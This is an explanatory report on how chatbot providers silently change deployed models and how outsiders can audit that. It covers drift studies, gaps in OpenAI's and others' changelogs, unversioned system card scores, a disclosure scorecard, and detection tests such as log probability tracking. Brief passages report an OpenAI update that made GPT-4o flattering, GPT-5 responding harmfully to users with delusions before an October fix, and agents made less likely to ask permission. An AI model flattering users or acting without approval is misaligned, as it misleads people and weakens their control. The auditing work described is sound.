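Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with a test run in mid-August, soon after GPT-5's launch. The August run came from SpiralBench, a public benchmark on which they had based their method, and the comparison uses the same 14 opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior, but by October the balance had reversed.

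GPT-4o was tested in both August and October, and its results were about the same. This is a check on the method, because GPT-4o's scores would probably have moved if the simulated user or the grading had changed between the two tests. The size of the reversal is less certain. GPT-5 itself graded this comparison, and its October scores give a ratio of helpful to harmful behavior of roughly 10 to 1, while the human graders' scores give about 2.6 to 1.

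Kirgis and colleagues tested "gpt-5-chat-latest", an alias that was meant to switch to a new model whenever ChatGPT's model changed. They conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a model can change this much while its name and version stay the same, but the version behind the alias may have changed.

On October 3, OpenAI announced that it was updating GPT-5 Instant to recognize distress better, calm conversations down and point people to crisis services. Those are among the behaviors that Kirgis and colleagues scored as helpful. The update is the most likely cause of the reversal, but this isn't certain, because OpenAI said only that the update was starting to reach ChatGPT users that day and did not say when the API alias moved.

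If that update was the cause, OpenAI partly disclosed the change. It gave a date, a reason and a fair description of what users would notice. It did not give the new version its own identifier, say how large the effect was or show any answers from before and after. A researcher who read the note would have known to repeat the August tests, but could not have used the alias to return to the August model and check how much had changed.

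### One GPT-4.1 snapshot, a year apart

A fixed snapshot should be a better test of silent change than an alias. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested a snapshot and retested it a year later. Language models acted as investors, reading a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then deciding whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same across 216 profiles, which varied the founder's name, pronouns and university. Each run presented every profile to a model 25 times, for 5,400 requests. Facchini ran the test on September 14, 2025, on September 14, 2026, and again five weeks later, making 248,400 requests over 13 months.

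Only one of the four models in the first round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini requested the same dated snapshot each time, and the prompt files from the two Septembers are byte-for-byte identical.

The main measure was how much more money went to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to founders from three less prestigious universities. Facchini expressed it as Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the amounts:

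$$d = \frac{\text{average for elite founders} - \text{average for other founders}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The value fell from 0.47 in 2025, or about €17,000 per founder, to 0.37 in 2026, or about €13,000. Some other effects changed more. In 2025, founders with French names received more than those with White American names ($d$ = 0.30), but that advantage was gone in 2026.

A joint test of nine such effects found that the overall pattern had changed (F = 3.29, p = 0.005). F measures the size of the changes relative to the noise, and p = 0.005 means that an unchanged model would produce a result at least this extreme about once in 200 tests.

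The evidence for any single effect is weaker. When Facchini treated each of the thousands of requests as independent evidence, the drop from 0.47 to 0.37 was statistically significant (p = 0.029). But the requests used only 36 founder names, and a model may respond similarly each time it sees the same name, so a stricter test treated the names as the units. It gave p = 0.084, or 0.585 after correcting for testing nine effects. None of the nine changes passed this test. Facchini also calculated that, even at the level of single requests, the design could reliably detect a change in this effect only if it was at least 0.10, the size of this drop.

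The October 2026 run was a null test. GPT-4.1's elite effect was 0.38, almost the same as five weeks earlier, and no other effect had detectably changed. The elite effect changed about ten times as much over the year as it did over those five weeks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the only repeat was in 2026, and without a second test in fall 2025, it is unclear whether the first result was typical.

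Other models were less steady. Between September and October 2026, the elite effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 although the model's identifier stayed the same, and this change did pass the stricter test. The effect in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini reads that as instability in the model, not drift. Testing such a model once a year could show a large change that was only hour-to-hour variation.

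Even if GPT-4.1 changed, the study can't show how. Facchini's records from 2025 do not include the model name that OpenAI's server returned, and no billing record for GPT-4.1 survives, so the only evidence that this snapshot answered is the code that requested it. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect the same model's output. OpenAI could also, in principle, have replaced the weights. Facchini prefers the infrastructure explanation but presents it as an interpretation.

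The snapshot's behavior probably changed somewhat, but much less than GPT-4's did between two named versions in 2023. The direction of the main bias did not change. All 16 of the study's runs with the original pitch, across five companies' models, favored founders from elite universities.

A bias can change form when one model replaces another. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's older model gave elite founders about €30,000 more than others. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more, but the gap in the chance of getting any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A record that tracked only the size of the investments would have shown the bias shrinking.

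### Models that disappear before anyone can retest them

Facchini also examined what the companies promise about changing and retiring models. The analysis covers public documents and contracts, as of October 29, 2026, from five model developers and Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek's models. One person coded the passages with help from a language model. Private contracts with large customers may differ.

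| Company | Stated notice before retiring a main model | What happened to the models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1 snapshot: 3 months' notice, shutdown due January 14, 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice, retired May 31, 2026 |
| Google | None for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months' notice, shut down June 1, 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still available |
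| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: withdrawn from its shared service May 14, 2026 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half their stated notice. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI did not say whether either applied. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay unchanged or available, and all let the company change or end the service. Anthropic, for example, states its 60-day notice period in documentation it can edit, not in its commercial terms.

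A provider can also replace a model while still accepting requests under its old name. Since October 8, 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but Facchini found no sign of such changes in the models' responses. A researcher who kept using the old name without reading the changelog would be comparing two different models.

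Researchers can learn less about a model after it is retired because they can no longer send it questions. Until GPT-4.1 is retired on January 14, a researcher who doubts a result about it can still send the snapshot the same questions, several times a day if necessary, to find out how much its answers normally vary.

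## What do the companies' changelogs tell the public?

To compare two versions of a chatbot, a researcher has to know that the chatbot changed and when. The usual place to look is a changelog (also called release notes), a company's dated public list of changes. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies and found that eight keep one. Most of the companies cover new models and price changes in some detail, but far fewer cover changes in the behavior of models already in use.

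### OpenAI's two lists

OpenAI keeps one list for its models and another for ChatGPT as a product. The Model Release Notes have 23 entries from September 12, 2025, to August 18, 2026. Sorted by subject, they come to:

| Subject | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New models, or new places to use one | 9 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 5, 2026 |
| Retired models | 4 | GPT-5.1, March 11, 2026 |
| How an existing model answers | 5 | GPT-5.3 Instant's tone, March 16, 2026 |
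| Settings | 1 | Thinking time, February 4, 2026 |
| Written policy | 4 | Model Spec, August 18, 2026 |

Sorting the entries involves some judgment. For example, OpenAI called GPT-5.3 Instant an "update", but it was a new model, so it is in the first row. A later entry announces another revision of the Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026. *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), from the changelog-collecting service Releasebot, lists November 6 as the day the service first detected that entry. Either OpenAI posted it late or Releasebot detected it late.

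The list of models has gaps. It includes the retirement of GPT-5.1 but not its launch. It also omits the launches of GPT-5.2 and of GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default model for all ChatGPT users in May 2026. Those launches are in the product list, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), but that list omits the July launch of GPT-5.6 Sol and all four revisions of the Model Spec. Neither list has an entry for the arrival of GPT-5.5 Thinking, which first appears in both on May 28, in a note that it was losing an editing feature called canvas. The lists also give different dates for GPT-4.5's removal from ChatGPT, June 27 in one and June 26 in the other.

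These gaps make changes in a chatbot's behavior harder to explain. A user who wondered why ChatGPT was swearing in August 2026 and checked the list of models would have found only the Model Spec revision for that month. The product list has two more plausible explanations. On August 6, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users and said that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default for Free and Go users that week. Either change could have altered how ChatGPT talks, though neither entry mentions swearing.

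Such things are hard to find in the product list. For October 2026 it has 19 different items, one of them printed twice, and only four concern a new or updated model. The rest are about features and subscriptions, such as a way to pay through the MoMo app in Vietnam. Researchers that month were finding errors in ChatGPT's answers to voting questions. None of the 19 items mentions voting information, so if OpenAI corrected any of those answers in October, it did not list the correction.

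OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its combined release notes for ChatGPT and the API, is similar. Its five entries for November 10 to 13 cover a payment wallet, a tool for changing employees' email addresses, a choice of countries for processing requests, a service for businesses and the retirement of two older voice modes.

### How OpenAI describes a change in behavior

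In a one-sentence entry on March 16, 2026, OpenAI wrote that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", and gave three sample phrases, including "You'll never believe…". This is the most useful of the five entries on how existing models answer, because an outsider can count such phrases. Someone who had saved a few hundred answers from early March could compare how often teasers appeared in them and in answers from April. In the February 10 entry, OpenAI promised that GPT-5.2 Instant would be "more measured and grounded in tone", which gives an outsider nothing to count.

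None of the five entries includes a measurement, an identifier for the new version, or a sample question with the old and new answers. The October 2025 entry about users in distress comes closest to a measurement. OpenAI said there that GPT-5 Instant now did as well on such conversations as its slower reasoning model, but it gave no figures.

The lack of identifiers quickly causes confusion. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Instant on May 5, 2026, and updated it on May 28 and June 24, so the name covered at least three versions within seven weeks. A newspaper that quoted "GPT-5.5 Instant" that summer could have meant any of them. In November 2025, a single OpenAI entry announced a coding model under two names, GPT-5-Codex-Max in the heading and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the text.

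OpenAI often mentions accuracy, but only in general terms. It described GPT-5.5 Instant as "more factually reliable" and the August update to GPT-5.6 Sol as having "more reliable facts". It did not identify any answer that had been wrong. Someone who had relied on ChatGPT's answer about a drug interaction or a tax rule could not tell from these entries whether to ask again.

OpenAI's entry for GPT-5.2, which gives the model's knowledge cutoff as August 2025, is probably the most informative about factual changes. Friedrich Merz had become chancellor of Germany by then, so a reader could predict that GPT-5.2 would name him without searching the web. Readers can use a cutoff date to work out which kinds of answers are likely to have changed, but not to explain why a model corrected its answer about a fact that had stayed the same.

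OpenAI is more exact on other subjects. When it renamed ChatGPT's thinking settings in June 2026, it printed a table with the old names beside the new ones. When it replaced its speech-to-text model, it said that the new one made at least 10% fewer word errors in the top languages it had tested. When it changed the default permission for new connections to health data, it explained that more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen the new default. Each of these entries was short, and OpenAI could give the same kinds of detail when it changes how ChatGPT answers.

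OpenAI reports changes in much more detail for Codex, its programming tool. Releasebot's *OpenAI Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the changelog for the version of December 1, 2026, which lists each change with a number and an engineer's username. One entry concerns a style guide for keyboard shortcut labels. The comparison is a little unfair, because Codex's code is public and programmers routinely record every edit to code. Nobody could usefully list the changes to a model's billions of weights this way. But a system prompt is ordinary text and a default setting is usually a single value, so OpenAI could log changes to both much as it logs changes to Codex.

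Even a good entry gives only a rough date for a change. OpenAI usually releases a change in stages, and its entries tend to give the day the first users get it. GPT-6 began to reach paying users of ChatGPT's chat tab on October 7, 2026, and free users a day later. Companies with Enterprise accounts had to wait until their administrators allowed it, so two people comparing answers that week could have been using different models.

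OpenAI also edits old entries without marking the edits. Between June and August 2026, it removed a stray comma from its note on the withdrawn o4-mini snapshot and reworded a sentence about a small coding model. These edits are trivial, but readers can find them, or any unmarked edit that matters, only by comparing saved copies of the page. OpenAI does sometimes date later additions. For example, it added a note to the product list's entry on a free subscription offer in India that the offer was over as of January 21, 2026.

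### Small changes that go unlogged

In early February 2026, an OpenAI employee answering questions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, said that ChatGPT's behavior can change because OpenAI changes a tool, edits the system prompt, adjusts the default thinking time or runs an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users. The employee wrote that OpenAI tries to be open about such changes in its changelogs, but "to be honest not every small change gets logged here". The employee also said that OpenAI had restored the Extended thinking setting after people pointed out that it had been cut, a detail missing from the release note.

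The employee made a stronger promise about the API, saying that OpenAI does not change a model's weights or behavior there after release, apart from bugs, small rounding effects and aliases that are meant to move. In June 2023, when users were complaining that OpenAI's models had got worse, its employee Logan Kilpatrick similarly said of the API, "The models are static there." Willison (2023) pointed out that Kilpatrick hadn't mentioned ChatGPT, and suspected that it got updates much more often. The 2026 statement makes explicit that developers can get a fixed model, while app users get whatever OpenAI is currently running.

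In a later discussion on the same forum, after the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI employee explained why the company doesn't rename models more often. The employee said that OpenAI wanted to avoid exhausting people with little changes, and that it gives a model a new name when the change is big. That is a reasonable aim for a product page, since few users would read a list of every edit to a prompt, and the important ones would be even harder to find than they are now. This reasoning applies only to what ordinary users see, so OpenAI could keep the short list for them and a complete one for researchers, as software companies often do.

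A bigger difficulty is that the company has to decide which changes are small before it knows their effects. OpenAI expected the update that made GPT-4o flattering to be subtle, but many users found the change obvious. A complete log would have let people look up what had changed without waiting for OpenAI to recognize that the change was important, though it would not have helped them predict the flattery.

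A company may announce a change in a chatbot's behavior but leave it out of the product's release notes. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI expanded access to "dots", agents in ChatGPT that keep working between conversations and can make purchases with the user's approval. In the announcement, which Releasebot reproduces, OpenAI said that it had added to the models behind dots since September and that a dot was now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given". That change is important because dots act on the user's behalf. ChatGPT's release notes for the same day cover availability, signing in to websites and a new activity screen, but not the change in asking permission. OpenAI did not say on which date between September and December the behavior had changed.

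### What the other companies record

Most companies do not document changes in behavior version by version. Abraham and Bucknall give the number that do as four of nine in one place and three in another. Only two of the nine point out changes that affect safety. Two publish their changelog in a machine-readable form, which would let an outsider set up an automatic alert for new entries.

The changelogs cover changes to the chat apps even less well. Of the seven companies with both an app and an API, only Mistral lists changes to its app's models in its developer changelog. A developer who builds on Google's Gemini, or a researcher who tests xAI's Grok through its API, can't rely on the developer changelog to learn that the public app has switched models. Meta disclosed the least overall about changes after release.

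Companies also differ in how they handle aliases. The clearest example is "deepseek-chat", the name developers use to reach the Chinese company DeepSeek's main model. It has been available since May 2024, and the model behind it went through ten documented releases over 19 months. When DeepSeek released version 2.5, it upgraded the model behind both "deepseek-chat" and a second name, "deepseek-coder", and kept both names so that existing programs would continue to work.

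A program that requests "deepseek-chat" gets the newest model without any edits. This is convenient for developers who always want the newest model, but a problem for those who have tested one version carefully and want to keep it. It is also a problem for research, since a result for "deepseek-chat" is hard to interpret without a date. But DeepSeek listed the releases publicly, so a reader who finds a dated answer from "deepseek-chat" in an old study can look up which release probably produced it. Someone with a dated answer from the ChatGPT app can often find the model's name but not which version of it was running.

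Google says that an alias on its cloud service always points to the latest stable Gemini model. Anthropic warned that its aliases "update over time", and starting with the Claude 4.6 generation it documents fixed identifiers instead. Groq, which runs other companies' models, automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. Developers can learn from policies like these that a name may come to refer to a different model, but not which model it refers to today. For that they need a table that matches each alias to its current snapshot, and only two of the nine companies publish one in a central place.

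### Texts that anyone can compare

A changelog is a company's own summary of what it changed. For some parts of a chatbot, the public can see the text itself and compare the old version with the new one. Programmers do this with a diff, a tool that marks every added or removed line, whether or not the company considers the change worth mentioning.

OpenAI's Model Spec is suited to this because OpenAI publishes it with an open changelog. It has revised the document at least five times since September 2025. The revision of September 12, 2025, changed which instructions should win when two conflict. Until then, the highest level of authority was called Platform, and it ranked equally with the System level. OpenAI renamed it Root and placed it above System. The full order is now:

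Root → System → Developer → User → Guideline

Under the old order, a System-level instruction had the same authority as the Spec's most basic rules, so rank alone did not settle a conflict between them. The new order puts the basic rules first. OpenAI said it made the change to clarify which parts of the Spec nobody can override in any conversation.

This is the precise before-and-after comparison that the entries on ChatGPT's manner lack. But the models' behavior may change earlier or later than the document. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-5 Instant update for people in distress on October 3, 2025, but did not extend the Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania until October 27. Anyone using the Spec to date the change in ChatGPT's handling of mental health would probably have placed it more than three weeks late. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values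 and character the company wants Claude to have, has the same limitation.

System prompts are closer to the running product, because the model receives them in every conversation. When OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, it announced the edit and described the intended effect but did not publish the new wording. Anthropic publishes dated prompts for Claude's apps but leaves readers to work out the effects, which can be hard. In Willison's comparison of the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the line naming Donald Trump as president appears only in the older prompt. A reader who saw only that difference might have concluded that Anthropic no longer wanted Claude to say he was president, but the answer had stayed the same. Conversely, if a company retrains a model without editing its prompt, a diff of the prompts will be empty even if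 many answers have changed.

Readers also can't tell from the wording of a new line in a prompt how much it matters. The limit on message length that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026 looked harmless even to the company's own engineers. Outsiders can isolate the effect of a new line, at least for the parts of the prompt that Anthropic publishes, by sending a model the old and new prompts through the API and comparing the answers.

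The published prompt may also differ from the one in use. After Grok's outbursts about South Africa in May 2025, xAI began putting Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that keeps past versions of each file and can show the differences between them. That makes it easy to see when xAI edited a file. But when Grok's old instructions accidentally returned that July, a public file could have revealed the change only if the file matched what Grok was receiving, including anything the surrounding code had added.

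## Do model cards describe the model people are using?

Companies usually publish a model's safety test results in a document separate from the changelog. Regulators, businesses and researchers increasingly treat these results as evidence of how a chatbot behaves, according to Abraham and Bucknall. The results are good evidence only if the company tested the same model it serves to the public.

### What a system card contains

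Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as a standard way to report a model's abilities, limits and test results. A card for a model that never changes doesn't need updating. Chatbot companies now often publish a longer document called a system card, which also covers the safeguards around the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, covers subjects such as the model's training, its ability to find security flaws and its behavior with teenagers. Many of the results are comparisons with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in third-party material, such as a web page, the success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

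Most of these scores don't directly describe what happens in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran its main safety tests on conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and without the filters and other safeguards it uses in the product. This is a sensible way to find a model's weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how the model behaves with those safeguards, which OpenAI can change after the tests.

The comparisons with older models are also hard to interpret. OpenAI warns that an older model's scores may come from a later version and may differ from those published at launch. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, so the "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the Astra card may not be the version described in Sol's own card. OpenAI also advises against comparing scores across cards because its tests and grading methods change, so readers can't use several years of cards to trace how ChatGPT's behavior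 has changed.

### Tracing a GPT-5 score to the API

To rely on a model card, outsiders need verifiable evidence that the model tested for the card is the one being served. Abraham and Bucknall show where this evidence is missing for GPT-5, one of the best-documented models they examined.

GPT-5's forty-page system card gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't state which snapshots produced them. OpenAI used those names for models it continued to update. An auditor who wants to check a score will find a dated snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07" in the API. If the auditor's results differ from OpenAI's, the model may have changed since OpenAI's test, or the auditor may have tested a different model.

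OpenAI could fix this by adding the snapshot's identifier to the card. The auditor would still have to trust OpenAI, which supplies the model name in each API response. Outsiders can't confirm that the weights, system prompt and safety classifiers behind that name match the ones in the test. ChatGPT users can't even find out the snapshot's name.

Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5's handling of delusions changed greatly between August and October 2025. Someone who read the original model card that October could not have told whether its scores still applied. OpenAI was still using names of this kind in 2026, when it reported results for "gpt-5.4-thinking" in that model's card.

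### How nine companies compare

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which rates what companies disclose about changes after release. It rates nine model developers on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, differences between the app and the API, retirement of old models, safety tests, repeatability and support for outside monitoring. It rates seven companies that host models for customers on four separate questions.

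One person scored all the companies, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a quotation for each score. A co-author checked whether this evidence justified the scores but did not rescore the companies. For every question on which all the companies got zero, the researchers also searched for counterexamples. The zeros are therefore more reliable than the exact totals, which depend on one person's judgment in borderline cases.

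The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. Meta had the lowest score, 8, and OpenAI the highest, 23. Cohere scored 22, but two questions about chat apps did not apply to it, so as a percentage it was slightly ahead of OpenAI (62.9% to 62.2%). Meta's API was open only to some developers for part of the study, which limited what the researchers could check. The totals also mix very different things, since a company can earn points for giving long notice before it retires a model as well as for naming the version it tested. The answers to individual questions are more useful:

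| What the company discloses | Companies |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in its API identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A snapshot that developers can keep using | 5 of 9 |
| The exact version it tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to match an API response to its safety tests | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
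| The snapshot that runs its chat app | 0 of 7 |

Most of the companies test their models and publish the results, but they don't label the results well enough for anyone to match them to a particular version. The missing labels for chat apps affect the most people. The lack of version-specific content policies seems much less serious, because a company can reasonably apply the same usage rules to all its models.

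The Scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may still be serving exactly the model it tested. The study doesn't show how often the deployed model differs from the tested one. Abraham and Bucknall want companies to be required to disclose a change or repeat their tests when a model's behavior or the system around it changes in specified ways.

### Anthropic's partial exception

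Anthropic is the only company that names the version it tested. It states in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it tested the final released snapshot. Its newer model identifiers refer to fixed snapshots, so a developer can request the model described in the card by name.

Abraham and Bucknall call this a partial exception because some of the scores for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Using the highest score is a cautious way to estimate danger, but that score may come from a snapshot that no customer can use.

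They also give Anthropic zero on whether outsiders can match an API response to its safety tests, which is debatable. Under their written definition, an outsider only needs to find the right evaluation for a response from public information, and a developer using Opus 4.7 arguably can. In their discussion, they apply a stricter standard, proof that the weights, prompt and classifiers are the same as in the test, which no company provides. Still, a named snapshot is useful even without proof, since a researcher who trusts the name can run new tests on the right model.

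Even when a model card names the exact snapshot, other parts of the product can change the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and identifies which one Anthropic used in each test. When the safeguards in Fable, the public version, detect a restricted subject, such as certain requests about biology or cybersecurity, the Claude app tells the user and sends the request to the most recent Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at Fable's release. A newer Opus could therefore change the answers Fable users get on these subjects, even if Fable itself stayed the same.

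This arrangement also complicated independent tests of Fable. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model had answered. Through the API, the same kinds of requests got a refusal by default. Some testers tried to measure Fable alone, while others included the refusals and the answers from Opus, so two testers could publish different scores for "Claude Fable 5" that were both correct.

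A chatbot's behavior also depends on its system prompt. Anthropic found that its new model had become worse in some ways at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by updating the Claude app's prompt, and planned to address it when training future models. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic again reports that safety instructions in the app's prompt improved the model's behavior. A developer who uses the API without those instructions may get the weaker behavior. People who use the app rely on a few lines of text that Anthropic can edit at any time, although outsiders have some chance of noticing if it removes them because it publishes its prompts.

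### The same model on different services

Many businesses get a model from a hosting company instead of its developer. On the Scorecard's four questions for hosts, six of the seven companies scored three points and Fireworks AI scored two. These scores don't reflect some differences that could affect answers. For example, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can respond differently on the two services.

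Hosts can also store a model's weights less precisely, and Together AI is the only one of the seven that publishes the precision it uses. Together AI and Groq both offer OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI's customers can find out how precisely their host stores the weights. Together AI shows that a host can disclose such details and stay in business.

Old models may stay available longer on one service than on another. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later. This gave researchers more time to test the model, though they would have needed to check whether Bedrock's filters and settings matched Anthropic's.

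### What the Transparency Index found

Other researchers have rated how companies document changes more favorably. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, on topics from training data to their models' effects on society. The average was 40.69, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14. The average was 58 the year before, but 55 of the questions were new and only nine were unchanged, so some of the fall may reflect a harder test. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, so the results depend less on one person's judgment than the Scorecard's do.

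All 13 companies got the point for publishing a changelog, but six of them (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclosed no protocol for how they label, update and retire versions. Wan and colleagues think this can make it hard for developers to understand changes or be sure they are using the right version.

A company can earn the Index's changelog point without telling users how its chatbot's answers have changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which explains Anthropic's scores, a company needed a version-by-version record of features, fixes or performance improvements. Anthropic earned the point with a list of mostly launches and new features. The Index's sample answer was more informative, with a date, a dated model name and an improvement from 62% to 82% on a mathematics test. OpenAI's notes on how existing ChatGPT models answer are much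 less informative than the sample.

The Index also shows how hard it would be to check a card by repeating its tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them, and only IBM did so for tests of risks. Anthropic told Stanford CRFM that it keeps some tests private because they contain dangerous information and to keep the questions out of training data. A model that had seen the questions in training could score well without being any safer. These are good reasons to keep some questions secret, but outsiders then can't check whether an updated model would still earn the scores in its card.

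### Revisions to published cards

Companies revise their cards after release. OpenAI added six dated entries to the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026. In the September 22 entry, OpenAI announced corrected scores on HealthBench, a set of tests on health questions, because it had set up the earlier tests incorrectly. The entry includes neither the old scores nor the new ones. A hospital that had used the old scores to choose a model would have to find its own copy of the earlier card to see how much they had changed.

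On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix on its dots agents. Anyone relying on the appendix would also need to read the December announcement that OpenAI had changed how often dots ask for permission.

Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card on June 11, 2026, two days after publishing it. Several corrections were small, such as fixing charts labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable" and a test result that had come from the "high" effort setting, not "max". Anthropic also updated the card to match a change in the product. It had made its limits on AI-development work visible, so it rewrote the card's description of them, and it removed a footnote that no longer applied.

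Anthropic listed the sections it had changed but did not show the old and new wording side by side. Part of the original text survives in the Hacker News discussion of the *System Card*, where a reader had quoted its statement that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

OpenAI also publishes addenda, shorter documents that supplement an earlier card. A copy of its list of cards saved by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages, includes five addenda and updates in the GPT-5 series. Four are for newly named models, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The other is called "Sensitive conversations", which suggests that it concerns the October 2025 changes to how GPT-5 responds to people in distress. If so, OpenAI does sometimes document a safety change to an existing model this way, but only one of these five documents is an example. A company can also correct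 its earlier reporting in a new card, as xAI did in the Grok 4.1 card.

The companies announced all of these changes. Nobody can tell from a change log how often a company edits a card without recording it. To find out, someone would have to compare saved copies of the card, as with OpenAI's release notes.

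## Can outsiders detect a change by themselves?

Changelogs and model cards leave out many changes, but anyone who can send a model questions can look for changes in its answers. The tester asks the same questions before and after a suspected update, then has to work out whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames this as a question about distributions. A distribution is the full set of responses a model could give, with the probability of each. The tester wants to know whether $P$, the distribution behind the first batch, equals $Q$, the distribution behind the second. Nobody can observe $P$ or $Q$ directly, so a test can only measure how surprising the two batches would be if nothing had changed.

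### A test that sends one letter

Chauvin and colleagues devised a very cheap test, log probability tracking, which sends the model a single letter, "x". Some APIs report the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the 5 to 20 most likely first tokens of its reply. If an update lowers a token's probability from 61% to 45%, the model will still often begin with that token, so a single reply may look the same as before, but the reported logarithm will fall from about −0.5 to about −0.8.

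Log probabilities also fluctuate a little between identical requests, so the test compares averages:

1. Send "x" several times, asking for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the possible first tokens.
2. Do the same again later.
3. Average each token's log probability within each batch.
4. For each token, take the difference between the two averages, ignoring its sign. The average of these differences is $S$.

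$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens that appear in either batch, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token $i$. If a token is missing from one response's list, the researchers give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.

Suppose a tester sends "x" three times on Monday and three times on Tuesday, and the API reports two tokens, "It" and "You". The numbers in this example are invented:

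| Request | "It" | "You" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Monday, 2 | −0.52 | −1.22 |
| Monday, 3 | −0.48 | −1.18 |
| Tuesday, 1 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| Tuesday, 2 | −0.78 | −0.98 |
| Tuesday, 3 | −0.82 | −1.02 |

The average for "It" falls from −0.50 to −0.80, a difference of 0.30. The average for "You" rises from −1.20 to −1.00, a difference of 0.20. $S$ is the average of the two, 0.25.

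To find out whether 0.25 is large, the tester randomly shuffles the day labels among the six responses, keeping three for each day. If the model hasn't changed, the labels are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often give an $S$ as large as the real one. There are 20 ways to assign the labels, and only two give 0.25: the real assignment and the same one with the days swapped. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Three requests a day are too few to rule out chance, even though Monday's and Tuesday's numbers don't overlap. With five requests a day and an equally clean split, there would be 252 possible assignments and the p-value would be 0.008. In practice, a computer tries a random selection of the possible shuffles.

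A one-letter prompt is enough to detect a change to the weights, because the change usually shows up even in replies to unrelated prompts. A 33-token prompt improved accuracy by only about 1%.

### Accuracy and cost

To measure their test's accuracy on known changes, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small models by training them on a few more conversations, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They then compared their test with two older approaches.

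Model equality testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, uses whole responses. The tester asks the model to continue 25 snippets of text, such as the start of a Wikipedia paragraph, ten times each. The similarity of two responses is the number of positions at which they match. The test then combines three averages:

$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

$\bar{k}_{PP}$ and $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ are the average similarities within each batch, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average similarity between responses from different batches. If the model hasn't changed, responses from different batches resemble each other as much as responses from the same batch, so $D$ is close to zero.

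The other approach was to repeat a benchmark, in this case 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and compare the scores. The results were as follows, with costs at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | What the tester compares | Accuracy | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of the first token after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
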